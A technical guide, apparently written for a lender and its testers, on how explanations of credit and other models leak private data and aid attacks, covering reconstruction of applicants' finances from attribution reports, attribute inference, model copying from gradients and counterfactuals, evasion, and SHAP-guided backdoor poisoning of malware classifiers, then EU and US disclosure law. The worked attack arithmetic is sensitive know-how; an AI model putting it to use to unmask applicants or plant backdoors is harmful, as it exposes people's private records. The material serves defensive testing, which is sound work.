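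An attacker who holds a stolen report has the attribution but may not know w or the mean. Two invented applications supply both. The weight is the change in the attribution divided by the change in the feature, and the mean follows from either application. At the lender, a thief with a broker's password could submit these:

| | Income | Debt | Late payments | Years at address |
|---|---|---|---|---|
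| First invented application | £30,000 | £5,000 | 0 | 2 |
| Its attributions | −32 | +25 | +30 | −12 |
| Second invented application | £50,000 | £15,000 | 2 | 10 |
| Its attributions | +48 | −25 | −30 | +12 |
| Weight | +4 per £1,000 | −5 per £1,000 | −30 each | +3 per year |
| Mean | £38,000 | £10,000 | 1 | 6 |
| Attributions in the stolen report | −24 | −10 | −30 | −6 |
| Reconstructed applicant | £32,000 | £12,000 | 2 | 4 |

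The income attribution rises by 80 points over a difference of £20,000, or four points per £1,000. The first application's income attribution is 32 points below zero, which puts its income £8,000 below the mean, so the mean is £38,000. The last row matches the refused applicant in every detail. The score of 530 alone would not have revealed these details, because many combinations of income, debt, late payments and years produce the same total.

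The same method works on any scale. Suppose another lender's model returns a probability of repayment, and incomes of 30 and 50 (in thousands of pounds) receive attributions of −0.20 and +0.20. The weight is 0.40 / 20 = 0.02, and the mean income is 30 + 0.20 / 0.02 = 40. A stolen attribution of −0.30 then gives an income of 40 − 0.30 / 0.02 = 25, or £25,000.

Real explanations usually contain some error, because the explainer estimates SHAP values from a sample of combinations. Dividing by the weight turns that error into an error in the reconstructed fact. An error of two points shifts the lender's income estimate by £500. For a feature worth a tenth of a point per unit, the same error would shift the estimate by 20 units. The features that matter most to the decision are therefore the easiest to recover. In more complicated models, different incomes can also produce the same attribution,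 so the attribution alone isn't enough to tell them apart.

Oksuz and colleagues report that Toma and Kikuchi showed formally that their method recovers the private input without error when the SHAP values are exact and the model is a linear regression. Toma and Kikuchi also ran experiments on census, bank-marketing and credit-card data, using other models and approximate values, and the risk varied with the model and the search method. The claim that "SHAP leaks the input" is therefore exactly true of the lender's model but only partly true of many others.

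### Reconstruction on commercial platforms

Luo and colleagues tested reconstruction with explanation software from Google, Microsoft and IBM. They trained models, deployed them on the Google and Microsoft cloud services, and requested explanations as a customer would. They ran IBM's toolkit on their own computers, so that part tested the software rather than a live service. The experiments covered six real datasets and four kinds of model. They used 60% of each dataset to train the model, gave 20% to the attacker and took the victims from the remaining 20%, so none of the victims was in the training data.

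One attacker had records resembling the victims', requested explanations for those records and trained a small neural network to infer inputs from attributions. With 100 requests, the reconstructed features were off by an average of 10% of each feature's range. If the lender's applicants had incomes between £10,000 and £110,000, the average error would be £10,000, so the attacker could learn roughly how well off someone is but not their exact salary.

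The other attacker had no such records and submitted random inputs. For each number in the stolen report, the attacker looked for random inputs with a similar attribution and averaged their feature values. If those values were too spread out, the attacker gave no estimate. Luo and colleagues' summary says that with 100 requests, this attacker estimated at least 30% of features, with an average error of 14%, but their detailed results include two cases where it estimated only 28% and 29% of features.

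The reported 30% success rate counts features for which the attacker offered any estimate, accurate or not. The rate also depended heavily on the model. With 1,000 requests on credit-card data, the attacker gave estimates for 64% to 80% of a neural network's features across the three companies' software. For a random forest, which combines many decision trees, the range was 39% to 59%.

Important features were easier to recover, as the arithmetic for the linear case predicts. In the credit-card data, the feature most closely related to the model's output had an average error of 6%, and one with almost no relationship to it had an error of 28%. The error also depended on the type of explanation. On census data, it was 7.7% from SHAP-type values and 18.8% from LIME, which is close to the 19.3% from drawing random values from similar people. Luo and colleagues designed the attack for SHAP-type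 values, so its failure on LIME does not show that LIME is safe.

The comparison with random values makes the attack look somewhat better than it is. An attacker with no explanation would do better to guess the middle value every time. For a feature spread evenly across its range, random guesses are off by an average of 33% of that range, and the middle value by 25%. The baseline for measuring the leakage added by the explanation should be stronger still, an attacker who makes the best possible use of the prediction alone.

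Luo and colleagues' victims were not in the training data, so limiting what the model memorizes about its training records would not have protected them. For the same reason, a lender's model could pass every membership test and still expose current applicants. Dropout, a training technique that reduces overfitting, even made the attack more accurate in most of the settings the researchers tested, because it made the model's output smoother and easier to invert.

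### Pictures and hidden attributes

An explanation of an image is often itself an image, with bright areas over the parts that affected the decision. For a face, those areas may trace the eyes and mouth. Oksuz and colleagues describe how Zhao and colleagues used this layout to reconstruct pictures with a U-Net, a network that passes spatial detail directly from its early layers to its late ones. The U-Net rebuilt pictures better than a network that received the explanation as a plain list of numbers. Giving the attacker several explanations, one for each possible class, improved the reconstructions further.

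The usual measures of a reconstruction's success compare pixels, which can understate or overstate what an attacker learns. A blurred reconstruction may score poorly but still be recognisable, and a high score may come mostly from an accurate background. Oksuz and colleagues recommend also measuring whether the attacker learns what they want to know, such as the person's identity.

An explanation can reveal a sensitive attribute even when that attribute was removed from the model's input. In *Inferring Sensitive Attributes from Model Explanations*, Duddu and Boutet tested an attack designed to infer attributes such as race and sex. The attacker trains a classifier on explanations of decisions about people whose attributes are known, then applies it to the explanation of a decision about someone else. They tested the attack both when the model used the attribute and when the developers had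 left it out of the inputs and the training data. According to Oksuz and colleagues, it worked in both cases, across four datasets and four kinds of model. The attack worked better with explanations alone than with predictions alone, and combining the two did not consistently help.

The second case relies on proxies, which are features that tend to go with the missing one. Suppose the lender never asks for an applicant's sex, but its female applicants more often have lived only a short time at their current address and have few late payments. The attributions for those two features would then differ on average between women and men, and a classifier could learn to infer sex from them.

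An accuracy figure for this attack means little unless it is compared with what the attacker could infer without the explanation. If 70% of applicants are men, an attacker who always answers "man" is right 70% of the time. An attacker who already has the application form can use the proxies directly, so the explanation may add nothing. The harm is clearest when the attacker has only the report, like the thief with access to the broker's mailbox.

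### Explanations made from real people's records

Some explainers disclose personal data directly. An influence-based explanation lists the training records that most affected a decision. If a person's record is in the training data, an explanation of a decision about them will often list it, which proves that it was used in training. Shokri and colleagues also tried to recover the whole training set through repeated requests. Random requests soon stopped producing new records, because a few unusual records influenced almost every decision. They then designed a method that searches for inputs where the records already found have little influence. On data with many features, it recovered almost the entire training set. Records from minority groups were at high risk of disclosure, since unusual records tend to have more influence on a model.

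A counterfactual can also expose a real person's record. NICE, one of the methods that Hamdache and colleagues attacked, starts from a nearby reference record that received the other decision and replaces feature values to build the counterfactual. Any value that differs from the applicant's own may therefore come from a real customer's record.

Removing the customer's name may not be enough to protect them. Suppose the lender adds occupation and town to its application form, then refuses a vet in a small town and shows them a similar application that it approved. The approved applicant is a vet in the same town, with 11 years at their address, an income of £61,000, debts of £48,000 and one late payment. If the town has only two vets, the refused vet knows whose debts these are. This is called re-identification. The reader recognises the person from facts that many people know (the occupation,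 the town and the years at the address) and so learns the private facts in the record.

Oksuz and colleagues leave re-identification through counterfactuals out of their comparison of attacks, so they give no success rate for it. The lender can measure its own exposure by comparing every counterfactual in a large sample with the training and reference data. For each one, it should check whether a customer has the same values and how many customers share the facts an outsider might know. One match in a town is a problem even if the model performs perfectly on a membership test.

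### What a sound test reports

The lender's testers need to know which borrowers are members, meaning their records were used to train the model. They can divide past borrowers at random, train a test version of the model on half of them and hold back the rest. The split must be random because if the members were all customers from 2022 and the non-members all from 2026, an attack might succeed by using a rise in incomes to tell the groups apart. For reconstruction tests, the victims should be people outside the training data, and a separate group should supply the records the attacker is assumed to have.

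Oksuz and colleagues recommend reporting the share of members found at a false-alarm rate of 1%, and at 0.1% or lower if the sample is large enough. With 5,000 non-members, a rate of 0.1% means five false alarms. Chance would often move the count between two and nine, so the test can't reliably distinguish a rate of 0.05% from one of 0.15%. With 500 non-members, the testers would expect an average of 0.5 false alarms and could not measure the rate.

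| Item | Membership test | Reconstruction test |
|---|---|---|
| People at risk | Past borrowers | Anyone with an explanation report |
| Attacker's knowledge | Number of records of known membership, and how closely they resemble the training data | Similar records, if any, and how many invented applications the attacker may submit |
| Comparison | The same attack without the explanation | The same attack without the explanation, and always guessing the middle or commonest value |
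| Main result | Share of members found at 1% and 0.1% false alarms, with the AUC | Error for each feature, and share of people whose value comes within a stated margin |
| Easily omitted | Share of accusations that would be right at a realistic p; "no explanation found" replies | Features for which the attacker gave no estimate; accuracy on sensitive attributes |

The margin of error allowed in the reconstruction test should depend on the harm being considered. A thief who wants to impersonate the applicant may need to know their income to within £1,000, while a fraudster choosing whom to target may only need it to within £10,000. Averaging the results across all features could hide an attack that recovers debt exactly but everything else badly.

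The report should also show how the results vary between people. Oksuz and colleagues note that unusual records repeatedly leak more than others, so the lender might list results separately for very high incomes, recent arrivals and other small groups. Some attackers exploit this by choosing their targets. Ma and colleagues' attack, which Oksuz and colleagues also review, labels people as members only if their records seem especially vulnerable, which makes it more accurate but means it ignores most members. For a test of this kind, the report has to state how many people the attacker passed over, how the attacker chose the rest, and whether someone outside the lender would have had the information to make that choice.

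## Testing whether explanations help someone copy or evade the model

A rival with a broker account can use the lender's portal to copy its scoring model. *Model extraction from counterfactual explanations* (Aïvodji, Bolot and Gambs, 2020) distinguishes two motives for doing this. A thief wants a product to use or sell, so the copy must be accurate. An attacker doing reconnaissance wants to study the original, so the copy needs high fidelity, the share of inputs on which it gives the same output as the original.

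A copy can be accurate without being faithful, that is, without matching the original model's decisions. If the lender's model and the copy are each right about 80% of applicants, the two may agree on as few as 60%, because their mistakes could fall on different people. This might not matter to a rival lender, but it would matter to someone planning to deceive the original, because a faithful copy lets them test altered applications without the lender logging the attempts. The strictest goal is functional equivalence, which means the copy gives the same output as the original for every possible input.

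### What each kind of reply is worth

The lender's model is simple enough that we can count exactly how many explanations and scores someone needs to copy it. Its gradient consists of the four weights, so someone who has the gradient needs only one score to calculate the starting points (530 − 4 × 32 + 5 × 12 + 30 × 2 − 3 × 4 = 510). Two attribution reports also reveal the weights, as in the reconstruction attack.

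Copying the model from counterfactuals takes slightly longer. The refused applicant is told that an income of £44,500 would have led to approval. If a broker resubmits the case with £1,000 more debt, the figure rises to £45,750, so £1,000 of debt counts as much as £1,250 of income. If the broker instead adds one late payment, the figure is £52,000, and if the broker adds one year at the address, it is £43,750. The broker can work out the complete approval rule from these four replies, but not the scores.

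| What the portal returns | Applications needed | With 100 features | What the copier gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score and gradient | 1 | 1 | The whole model |
| Score and attributions | 2 | 2 | The whole model |
| Decision and counterfactual | 4 | 100 | The exact approval rule |
| Score only | 5 | 101 | The whole model |
| Decision only | About 24 | About 600 | The approval rule, to within about £500 of income |

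As long as the portal returns scores, explanations save someone copying this lender's model three or four applications, so hiding them would do little to keep the model secret. If the model had 100 features, attributions would cut the number of applications needed from 101 to two, and the decision to release them would matter much more.

### Copying from gradients

Few commercial models are weighted sums, so researchers have measured how much explanations help someone copy a neural network. Milli, Schmidt and colleagues (2018) carried out the first attack of this kind in *Model Reconstruction from Model Explanations*. They trained each copy on pictures the original had not seen. One version of the copy learned to match only the original's predictions, while the other learned to match its gradients as well.

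| Model copied | Task | Queries with gradients | Queries with predictions only |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-layer network | Handwritten digits | 1 | 784 |
| Small image network | Handwritten digits, to 95% accuracy | 10 | 1,000 |
| The same design | CIFAR-10 photographs | 100 | 10,000 |
| VGG11 and ResNet-18, two larger image networks | CIFAR-10, to 75% accuracy | About a tenth as many | — |

The saving shrank from a hundredfold or more on the simplest models to about tenfold on the larger ones. It also depended on the copier's guess about the original model's design. Gradients helped very little when the team copied VGG11 using a ResNet-18. The networks tested were small even for 2018, and the trend gives no reason to expect a hundredfold saving on a large modern model.

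A gradient is also a long reply, with one number for each of the 784 pixels in a digit picture, so ten gradients hold at least 7,840 numbers. Gradients therefore reduce the number of requests a copier makes more than the amount of information it receives, and a limit on requests alone would not account for how much information each reply contains.

Later work removed the need for the copier to have suitable pictures. In data-free extraction, the copier trains a second network to generate pictures for training the copy. Training this second network requires the original model's gradients, which the copier usually has to estimate from many predictions. An attack called MEGEX gets them directly from the explanations instead. According to Oksuz and colleagues, its copy reached 81% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with 2.5 million queries, while the same approach without explanations needed 20 million. With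 20 million queries, MEGEX's copy reached 92%.

The eightfold reduction is large, but it still leaves 2.5 million queries. At the lender's limit of 50 a day, one account would need about 137 years to send them. The result matters for services that answer millions of requests from each customer, but hardly at all for a loan portal.

Smoothing the gradient does not reliably prevent copying. Milli and colleagues found almost no difference between raw gradients and SmoothGrad's averaged ones. MEGEX worked well with SmoothGrad on two image datasets but less well on CIFAR-10. Testers therefore have to use the exact explanations the service returns.

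### Counterfactuals and the decision boundary

Suppose a model has two inputs, a and b. It refuses the point (2, 1), and the nearest point it accepts is (4, 2). If the boundary is a straight line, the shortest path from the refused point meets it at a right angle. This path moves two steps in a for every step in b, so the boundary must have the form 2a + b = c. The point (4, 2) lies on the boundary, so c = 2 × 4 + 2 = 10. One reply is therefore enough to work out the whole rule, which is that the model accepts any point where 2a + b is at least 10.

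The shortcut requires straight-line distance. The lender's distance measure favours changing one feature, so its counterfactuals move only the income and the copier needs four of them. Dissanayake and Dutta (2024), in *Model Reconstruction Using Counterfactual Explanations*, proved that the right angle also holds for any smoothly curved boundary. Each counterfactual then gives the slope of the boundary at one point, and a copier with enough of them can reconstruct the curve.

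Four years earlier, Aïvodji and colleagues were the first to study copying from counterfactuals, using a simpler method. They sent cases to a neural network that predicts from US census records whether someone earns more than $50,000. They added the prediction and counterfactual from each reply to a training set, treating the counterfactual as another labelled person, and trained a copy on that set. The table gives the copy's fidelity on the census data. The middle column is for an attacker who knows how common each value of each feature is, but not which values go together.

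| Queries | Attacker has similar records | Attacker knows how common each value is | Attacker knows neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 89% | 86% | 82% |
| 250 | 92% | 89–90% | 83–84% |
| 500 | 92–94% | 92% | 84–86% |
| 1,000 | 94–95% | 93–94% | 84–86% |

A copy trained only on the predictions from 8,059 queries reached 81%. Aïvodji and colleagues therefore conclude that an attack using counterfactuals beats an ordinary attack that makes eight times as many queries, even when the attacker knows nothing about the population.

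That comparison probably overstates how much counterfactuals help. The baseline copy, trained on predictions, was 76% accurate, but about 76% of the people in this dataset earn $50,000 or less, so answering "low income" for everyone would have done as well. On the credit-card data in the same study, the baseline's 78% accuracy also matches the share of people in the larger group. Both baselines may have learned almost nothing, in which case the right-hand column is only a few points better than a constant answer. The other two columns are more convincing, since 93% is well above what a constant answer could achieve.

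### When the copy draws the line in the wrong place

Training a copy of the model on counterfactuals as if they were ordinary records causes an error that Wang, Qian and Miao (2022), in *DualCF*, call decision boundary shift. For example, a lender might refuse an application with an income of £20,000 and give as its counterfactual the same application with an income of £44,500. The real cut-off is close to £44,500, but a copy trained on that pair will tend to place it midway, at about £32,000, because training usually leaves a margin on both sides.

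Wang and colleagues correct this by also requesting the counterfactual of the counterfactual. In the two-input example, suppose the explainer steps slightly past the boundary each time. The first reply is (4.2, 2.1), which the model accepts, and the second is (3.8, 1.9), which it refuses. Their midpoint, (4, 2), is on the boundary, and the difference between them points along the same two-to-one direction as before. Wang and colleagues proved that one such pair is enough to copy any linear model exactly. On neural networks trained on credit and housing data, their method gave the highest fidelity when queries were few. Its lead over the other attacks narrowed with more queries, because many plain predictions are enough to train a good copy.

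The second request asks why the model *accepted* a case, which a lender rarely explains. Explaining only refusals is a reasonable policy for other reasons, but Dissanayake and Dutta showed that it doesn't prevent copying. In their test, the service gave counterfactuals only to refused applicants. They changed the training to penalize the copy for placing a counterfactual on the refused side, but not for placing it just inside the accepted side, so the copy's boundary could settle close to the counterfactuals. With 400 queries, the copies agreed with the original on 94% to 99% of test cases across four datasets, compared with 89% to 92% for Aïvodji and colleagues' method.

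The method of finding counterfactuals made more difference. On the home equity credit data, copies reached 92% to 96% fidelity after 200 queries with most methods. They reached only 82% with a generative model, which proposes realistic applications well inside the accepted region. The same type of generator leaked the most about membership in Pawelczyk and colleagues' tests on home equity credit. A lender that chose it to protect the model could expose its past borrowers, so it needs to test for both copying and membership leaks before choosing.

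Copying can also be benign. Dissanayake and Dutta point out that credit applicants might pool their explanations to estimate their chances before applying, because in some countries each application lowers the applicant's credit score.

### Exact copies of decision trees

A decision tree divides applicants with a series of cut-offs, such as "debt above £15,000", so its regions are boxes. *From Counterfactuals to Trees* (Khouna, Ferry and Vidal, 2025) describes an attack that recovers every box. The attack starts with the full range of inputs and queries the model on the case in the middle. If the nearest counterfactual differs in debt, the attack divides the range at that level of debt and repeats the process in each part. When no counterfactual exists within a box, every case inside it receives the same decision and the attack can move on.

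The finished copy matches the original on every possible input, and the attacker knows it does. In tests on five public datasets, the attack produced an exact copy with orders of magnitude fewer queries than the earlier exact method, which also needed the service to name the branch of the tree that handled each case. The attack also works on random forests, where the number of queries grew more slowly than the size of the forest because the trees in a large forest often repeat one another. However, Khouna and colleagues tested forests on only one dataset, which had five features.

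In the worst case, the attack still needs many queries. If each of the lender's four features had ten cut-offs, the tree could have 11⁴ = 14,641 boxes. By Khouna and colleagues' formula, the attack would then need 29,281 queries, or about 19 months at 50 a day, though real trees are usually far simpler.

The attack also assumes that the explainer always returns the nearest counterfactual and searches only within the box that the attacker specifies. An ordinary loan portal does neither, but some portals let applicants rule out changes they can't make, such as a higher income, and a broker could use that option to restrict the search. A tester should find out how much control those settings give before dismissing the attack as theoretical.

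Oksuz and colleagues describe similar work on linear models, in which Otto and colleagues recover a classifier's exact parameters from a few well-chosen counterfactuals. Early attacks produced approximate copies from hundreds of replies. Later ones produce exact copies of particular kinds of model, sometimes from very few replies. No one has shown an exact copy of a large neural network made this way.

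### Attributions as a guide to the next query

An attribution can help a copier decide what to ask next, even when the model is too complicated for it to reveal a weight or a point on the boundary. Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday, who later wrote the survey, tested this with LIME and SHAP in *AUTOLYCUS* (2023). Their attack starts from a few example records and uses each explanation to find which features mattered most. It changes only those features, submits the new cases, and trains a copy on all the answers. They assumed the attacker knew the type of model.

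| Model copied | Guided by explanations | Exact attack without explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Decision tree, measurements of flowers | 100% agreement with 10 queries | 100% with 246 |
| Logistic regression, US census | 99.8% with 1,000 | 100% with 1,485 |
| Decision tree, US census | 93.7% with 1,000 | 100% with 18,323 |

The two attacks in the last row stopped at different points, so the eighteenfold difference in queries is not a like-for-like comparison. The final few percent of a tree often take the most queries to copy, because they lie in branches that few people reach. The table doesn't show how many queries the exact attack needed to reach 93.7%, or how many more the guided one would have needed to finish. On the logistic regression, where both came close to a perfect copy, the guided attack used about a third fewer queries.

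The attack failed on images because, according to the 2026 survey, LIME and SHAP scores for single pixels did not carry enough information to guide it. This is a limit of the method and does not mean that image models are protected in general. The survey also describes attacks by Yan and colleagues that train the copy to reproduce the original's explanations as well as its predictions. Training on explanations added 1.25 percentage points of accuracy on handwritten digits and 9.25 on CIFAR-10. Part of the advantage remained when the attackers computed the explanations themselves.

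### Counting the cost

A single figure such as "93% with 1,000 queries" leaves out most of what a lender needs to know. In Aïvodji and colleagues' results, an attacker with similar records already had 89% after 100 queries, which is two days' allowance on one broker's account. Stopping the attack there instead of at 1,000 would have lowered the attacker's result by about five points. The attacker who knew nothing about the population lacked realistic applications to send, and its results stopped improving at around 500 queries, so a tighter limit would have made even less difference.

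For this reason, Oksuz and colleagues recommend plotting fidelity against the number of queries. Separate curves for the attack with and without explanations show how much explanations improve fidelity at any number of queries, and how many fewer queries the attacker needs to reach any level of fidelity. A test at only one large number of queries could find no difference between the curves, as Wang and colleagues' results suggest, and miss a large reduction in the queries needed to reach a lower fidelity.

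The choice of test cases affects the height of both curves. Suppose one branch of a lender's tree approves applicants who have debts above £60,000 and no late payments, and only one applicant in 200 reaches it. A copy that gets this whole branch wrong and everything else right still has 99.5% fidelity on ordinary applicants, though a fraudster might care mainly about that branch. Khouna and colleagues therefore also measured fidelity on 3,000 cases spread evenly over all possible inputs. In Dissanayake and Dutta's census test, the copy had 94% fidelity on real people and 91% on evenly spread cases.

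The chart should count requests, because the lender's limit applies to them, and show the number of model calls beside them. A broker can get an exact SHAP explanation with one request, but computing the same attributions through the portal would take about 1,500 requests, or 30 days at 50 a day. Turning off explanations therefore greatly increases the number of requests needed to obtain each one. Without both counts, an attack that computes its own explanations will look much less efficient than one that receives them, even though both use the same information.

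Aïvodji and colleagues chose all their queries in advance, so someone copying the model could divide the queries among several brokers' accounts, and no single account would look unusual.

### Using an explanation to evade the model

Evading a model requires less knowledge than copying it, because a fraudster only needs to find a change that gets one bad application approved. Milli and colleagues say one reason a company may keep a model secret is that people who can see how it works may learn to game it, making its predictions less useful.

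The lender's counterfactual explanation lets a refused applicant lie about income more believably and in fewer attempts. The applicant earns £32,000 and learns that £44,500 was the lowest income that would have been approved. Without the explanation, the applicant could find that figure by trial and error, which took six applications in the earlier example. But fraud staff can look for someone who reports six different incomes in a week. The applicant could also claim £64,000 at the first attempt, but a large exaggeration is easier to catch against a payslip or a typical salary for the job.

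Evading a malware detector is harder because the altered program still has to run. In *Generating End-to-End Adversarial Examples for Malware Classifiers Using Explainability*, Rosenberg, Meir and colleagues (2020) used explanation methods to rank the features that made a particular file look malicious. They then altered those features one at a time, in ways that suited each feature and kept the program working. They also found that classifiers trained on different data, with different sets of features, tended to rely on similar ones. An attacker can therefore learn a good deal by explaining a classifier of their own, so keeping explanations private gives a security company only partial protection.

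An operator can measure how much its explanations help attackers by asking two groups of testers to take cases that the model correctly rejects and try to get them accepted. One group sees the explanations and the other does not, and both should have the same number of attempts. The testers' changes must preserve what makes the case harmful, since deleting the malicious code from a malware sample does not count as evading the detector. The operator should report the success rate, the number of attempts and the size of the changes. The lender should also report how many false applications its income check caught. If the check stops nearly all of them, the counterfactual adds little risk, however precise it is.

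### Choosing which training data to corrupt

Poisoning means adding misleading records to a model's training data. An attacker can use it to plant a backdoor, an unusual combination of features that the model learns to treat as harmless, and later add that combination to something harmful. The model behaves normally on everything else, so a routine accuracy test is unlikely to reveal the backdoor.

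In *Explanation-Guided Backdoor Poisoning Attacks Against Malware Classifiers*, Severi, Meyer and colleagues (2021) used SHAP values to choose the combination of features that triggers a backdoor. Security companies often train on files that outsiders submit. In the study, the attacker adds the chosen features to harmless programs and submits them. The company correctly labels the programs as harmless, so checking the labels doesn't reveal the attack. After training, malware with the same features can pass as harmless. The researchers demonstrated the attack on Windows programs, PDF documents and Android apps, against several types of model.

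The explanation helps the attacker choose a combination of features that the model is likely to learn from. A random combination might have no effect, or need many more planted records. To measure how much explanations help, the operator should train one test model on data with planted records that use a combination chosen from explanations, and another on data where the combination is random, then count how many harmful cases with each combination get through.

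The lender is less exposed to poisoning than a malware company because its training records are expensive to fake. An attacker who wanted to plant 1% of 20,000 past loans would have to take out 200 loans with the same odd combination of facts and repay them all, whereas anyone can submit a file to an open malware feed for free. An operator should therefore find out who can add records and what each one costs before testing for poisoning.

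### When changing the outcome is the point

One objection to treating any of this as an attack is that counterfactuals exist so that people can change their outcome, which lawyers and researchers call recourse. If the lender tells an applicant what would lead to approval and the applicant does it, the system has worked.

The difference lies in whether the change affects what the model is trying to predict, which here is whether the borrower will repay. Consider three ways for the refused applicant to gain the missing 50 points:

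| What the applicant does | New score | Likely effect on repayment |
|---|---|---|
| Pays off £10,000 of debt from savings | 580 | Improves, because monthly payments fall |
| Borrows £10,000 from a relative to pay off the same debt | 580 | Little or none, because the money is still owed |
| Claims an income of £44,500 | 580 | None |

The model can't tell these apart. Checking documents would catch the third, the only one that involves a false figure, but miss the second. The applicant in the second may have followed the advice in good faith, and the flaw is in the model, which counts recorded debt as if it were all debt.

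The lender can find out how often this happens by tracking repayment. Suppose that 94% of borrowers who score about 580 on their first application repay. Among 400 who reached that score after receiving a counterfactual, about 376 should repay if the improvements were real. If only 340 do, the shortfall is far too large to be chance, and some of the changes probably raised scores without making borrowers more likely to repay. People who apply twice may differ from other borrowers, so a fairer comparison is with people who reapplied without seeing a counterfactual. The lender should also separate the results by the feature that changed. Poor repayment among those who raised their stated income would point to weak income checks, while poor repayment among those who reduced their debt would suggest that the model is missing informal loans.

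## Deciding what each recipient may see

Refused applicants have a legal right to reasons, so the lender can't avoid these risks by refusing to explain. It can still choose how much to say, and to whom. If it has customers in the EU and the United States as well as in Britain, EU and US law set the least it must tell customers there.

### What EU law requires

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions about them. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes a related right not to be subject to decisions that a machine makes alone and that have legal or similarly significant effects. Where the law permits such decisions anyway, people can ask for human intervention, give their own view and contest the outcome. The right "to obtain an explanation of the decision reached"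 appears only in a recital, a part of the preamble that helps courts interpret the law. Lawyers disagreed for years about whether the GDPR gave anyone a right to an explanation.

*Automated credit assessment* (2025), a press release from the EU's highest court, the Court of Justice, describes its February 2025 judgment in case C-203/22. An Austrian mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria rated the customer's credit as too weak. The Court held that a company making such an assessment must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the person can understand which of their data it used and how. It suggested telling people how far a change in their data would have changed the result, as a counterfactual explanation does. Handing over the algorithm is not enough, because that is not a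 concise or intelligible explanation.

The ruling also limits what a company may withhold. If a company thinks an explanation would expose a trade secret or someone else's data, it must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests and decides how much the person may see. National law can't set a general rule that denies access whenever a trade secret is at stake. The lender can avoid disputes over other customers' privacy by choosing an explainer that creates counterfactuals by changing only the applicant's own record. If the explainer copies values from other customers' files, every request could lead to such a dispute.

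The ruling leaves the required level of detail open to argument. *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* (2026) cites an Amsterdam appeal ruling that a company has to disclose only aggregate weights. If these weights are how much each factor counts across all applicants, disclosing them would reveal little about most complex models, but it would reveal nearly all of the lender's model, which has four weights. The paper also treats the GDPR as an important guide to the explanations that the EU's consumer credit directive requires, because the two laws use similar language.

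### A newer right with an uncertain start

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a right to an explanation that applies even when the decision is not fully automated. According to the text on artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86* page, a person can obtain "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and of the main elements of the decision. The right covers decisions that are based on the output of certain high-risk systems and have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. Credit scoring is on the high-risk list, as Leaseurope, the leasing industry's European association, notes in *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules* (2026).

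Article 86 has applied since 2 August 2026, but it may not yet help the lender's applicants. In July 2026, the EU postponed the main rules for high-risk systems such as credit scoring to 2 December 2027. The amending regulation, available on EUR-Lex, does not change Article 86, and A&O Shearman's guide *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) confirms that provisions the EU did not postpone took effect in August. However, the postponed sections include the one that defines high-risk systems. The amended Act also exempts most high-risk systems already in use before the new date, unless their design changes significantly afterwards. In December 2026, a lender could therefore argue that the right exists but does not yet cover any credit-scoring system.

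The lender would gain little from winning that argument. Article 86 applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide the same right, and after C-203/22 the GDPR provides most of that right. The GDPR could change, however. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* reports that proposed amendments to the GDPR were still under negotiation when the AI Act changes took effect on 27 July 2026.

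### Notices of refusal in the United States

Since the 1970s, American lenders have had to give reasons for refusing credit. Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, requires the lender to send an adverse-action notice that states the specific principal reasons for a refusal or tells the applicant how to obtain them. A lender can't just say that the applicant fell short of its qualifying score. The official commentary says that more than four reasons are unlikely to help, and that the lender need not explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant.

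A notice listing "late payments, income, debt, time at current address" would therefore be acceptable for the refused applicant, provided those were the real reasons. No American or EU rule described here requires the exact attributions that the lender now sends. A short list of reasons meets the American requirement, and a counterfactual comes closest to what the Court of Justice suggested, so the lender can send both and leave out the attributions.

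### Reasons or numbers

Dropping the numbers makes a stolen report much less useful. With exact attributions, a thief who knows the lender's weights and averages can recover all four of the applicant's facts. Rounding each attribution to the nearest ten points helps less than it might seem to:

| Feature | Exact attribution | Rounded | What the thief can work out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | −24 | −20 | £31,750 to £34,250 |
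| Debt | −10 | −10 | £11,000 to £13,000 |
| Late payments | −30 | −30 | Exactly two |
| Years at address | −6 | −10 | One to four |

Each late payment is worth 30 points, so rounding to the nearest ten can't hide how many there were. Rounding does even less to protect the model. A rival who submits two invented applications with incomes £50,000 apart sees the income attribution change by about 200 points. The rounding error is at most ten points in total, so the rival knows the weight is between 3.8 and 4.2 points per £1,000.

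A ranked list of reasons reveals less, but it still gives away something about the applicant's income. All four reasons counted against the applicant, so the income must be below the £38,000 average. If the thief also knows that there were two late payments, which took 30 points off the score, then income must have taken off less than 30 because it comes second on the list. The income must therefore be above £30,500. A thief who doesn't know the number of late payments can't work out this lower limit.

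The applicant also needs to see which facts the lender used. Someone with one late payment can't challenge a record that wrongly shows two if the notice lists only "late payments". The lender can show those facts on a screen that only the applicant can open, and leave them out of any report it emails.

### How many counterfactuals, and how exact

A complete counterfactual is a copy of the application with a value changed. Anyone who steals it can directly read the applicant's debt, late payments and years at the address. The lender should therefore send only the value that changes, which is all the applicant needs (for example, "An income of £45,000 would have been enough").

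That figure is £500 above the true threshold. Rounding up is safe, because an income of £45,000 gives a score of 582. Rounding down to £44,000 would give 578, and an applicant who followed the lender's advice could still be refused. For debt, the lender has to round down.

Offering several alternatives helps people who can't change their income, but it also helps anyone copying the model. Oksuz and colleagues report that Aïvodji and colleagues' attack improved when the service returned several varied counterfactuals. For example, if the lender's reply offers either an income of £44,500 or a debt of £2,000, the copier learns that £12,500 of income counts as much as £10,000 of debt, which previously took two applications to find out. As a compromise, the lender can ask which fact the applicant could realistically change and answer for that one alone.

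### Who receives what

The lender's disclosure rules might look like this:

| Recipient | Reasons | Counterfactuals | Score | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applicant | Up to four, in order, with the facts used | One, rounded in the safe direction | No | After an identity check |
| Broker | No | No | No | Sees only the decision |
| Auditor | Exact attributions | As many as the test needs | Exact | On the lender's computers, for a fixed period |
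| Engineer | Exact attributions for test cases | As many as the work needs | Exact | Opens a real applicant's report only to fix a fault in it |
| Data protection authority or court | Whatever it needs to settle a dispute | The same | Exact | When the lender wants to withhold something |

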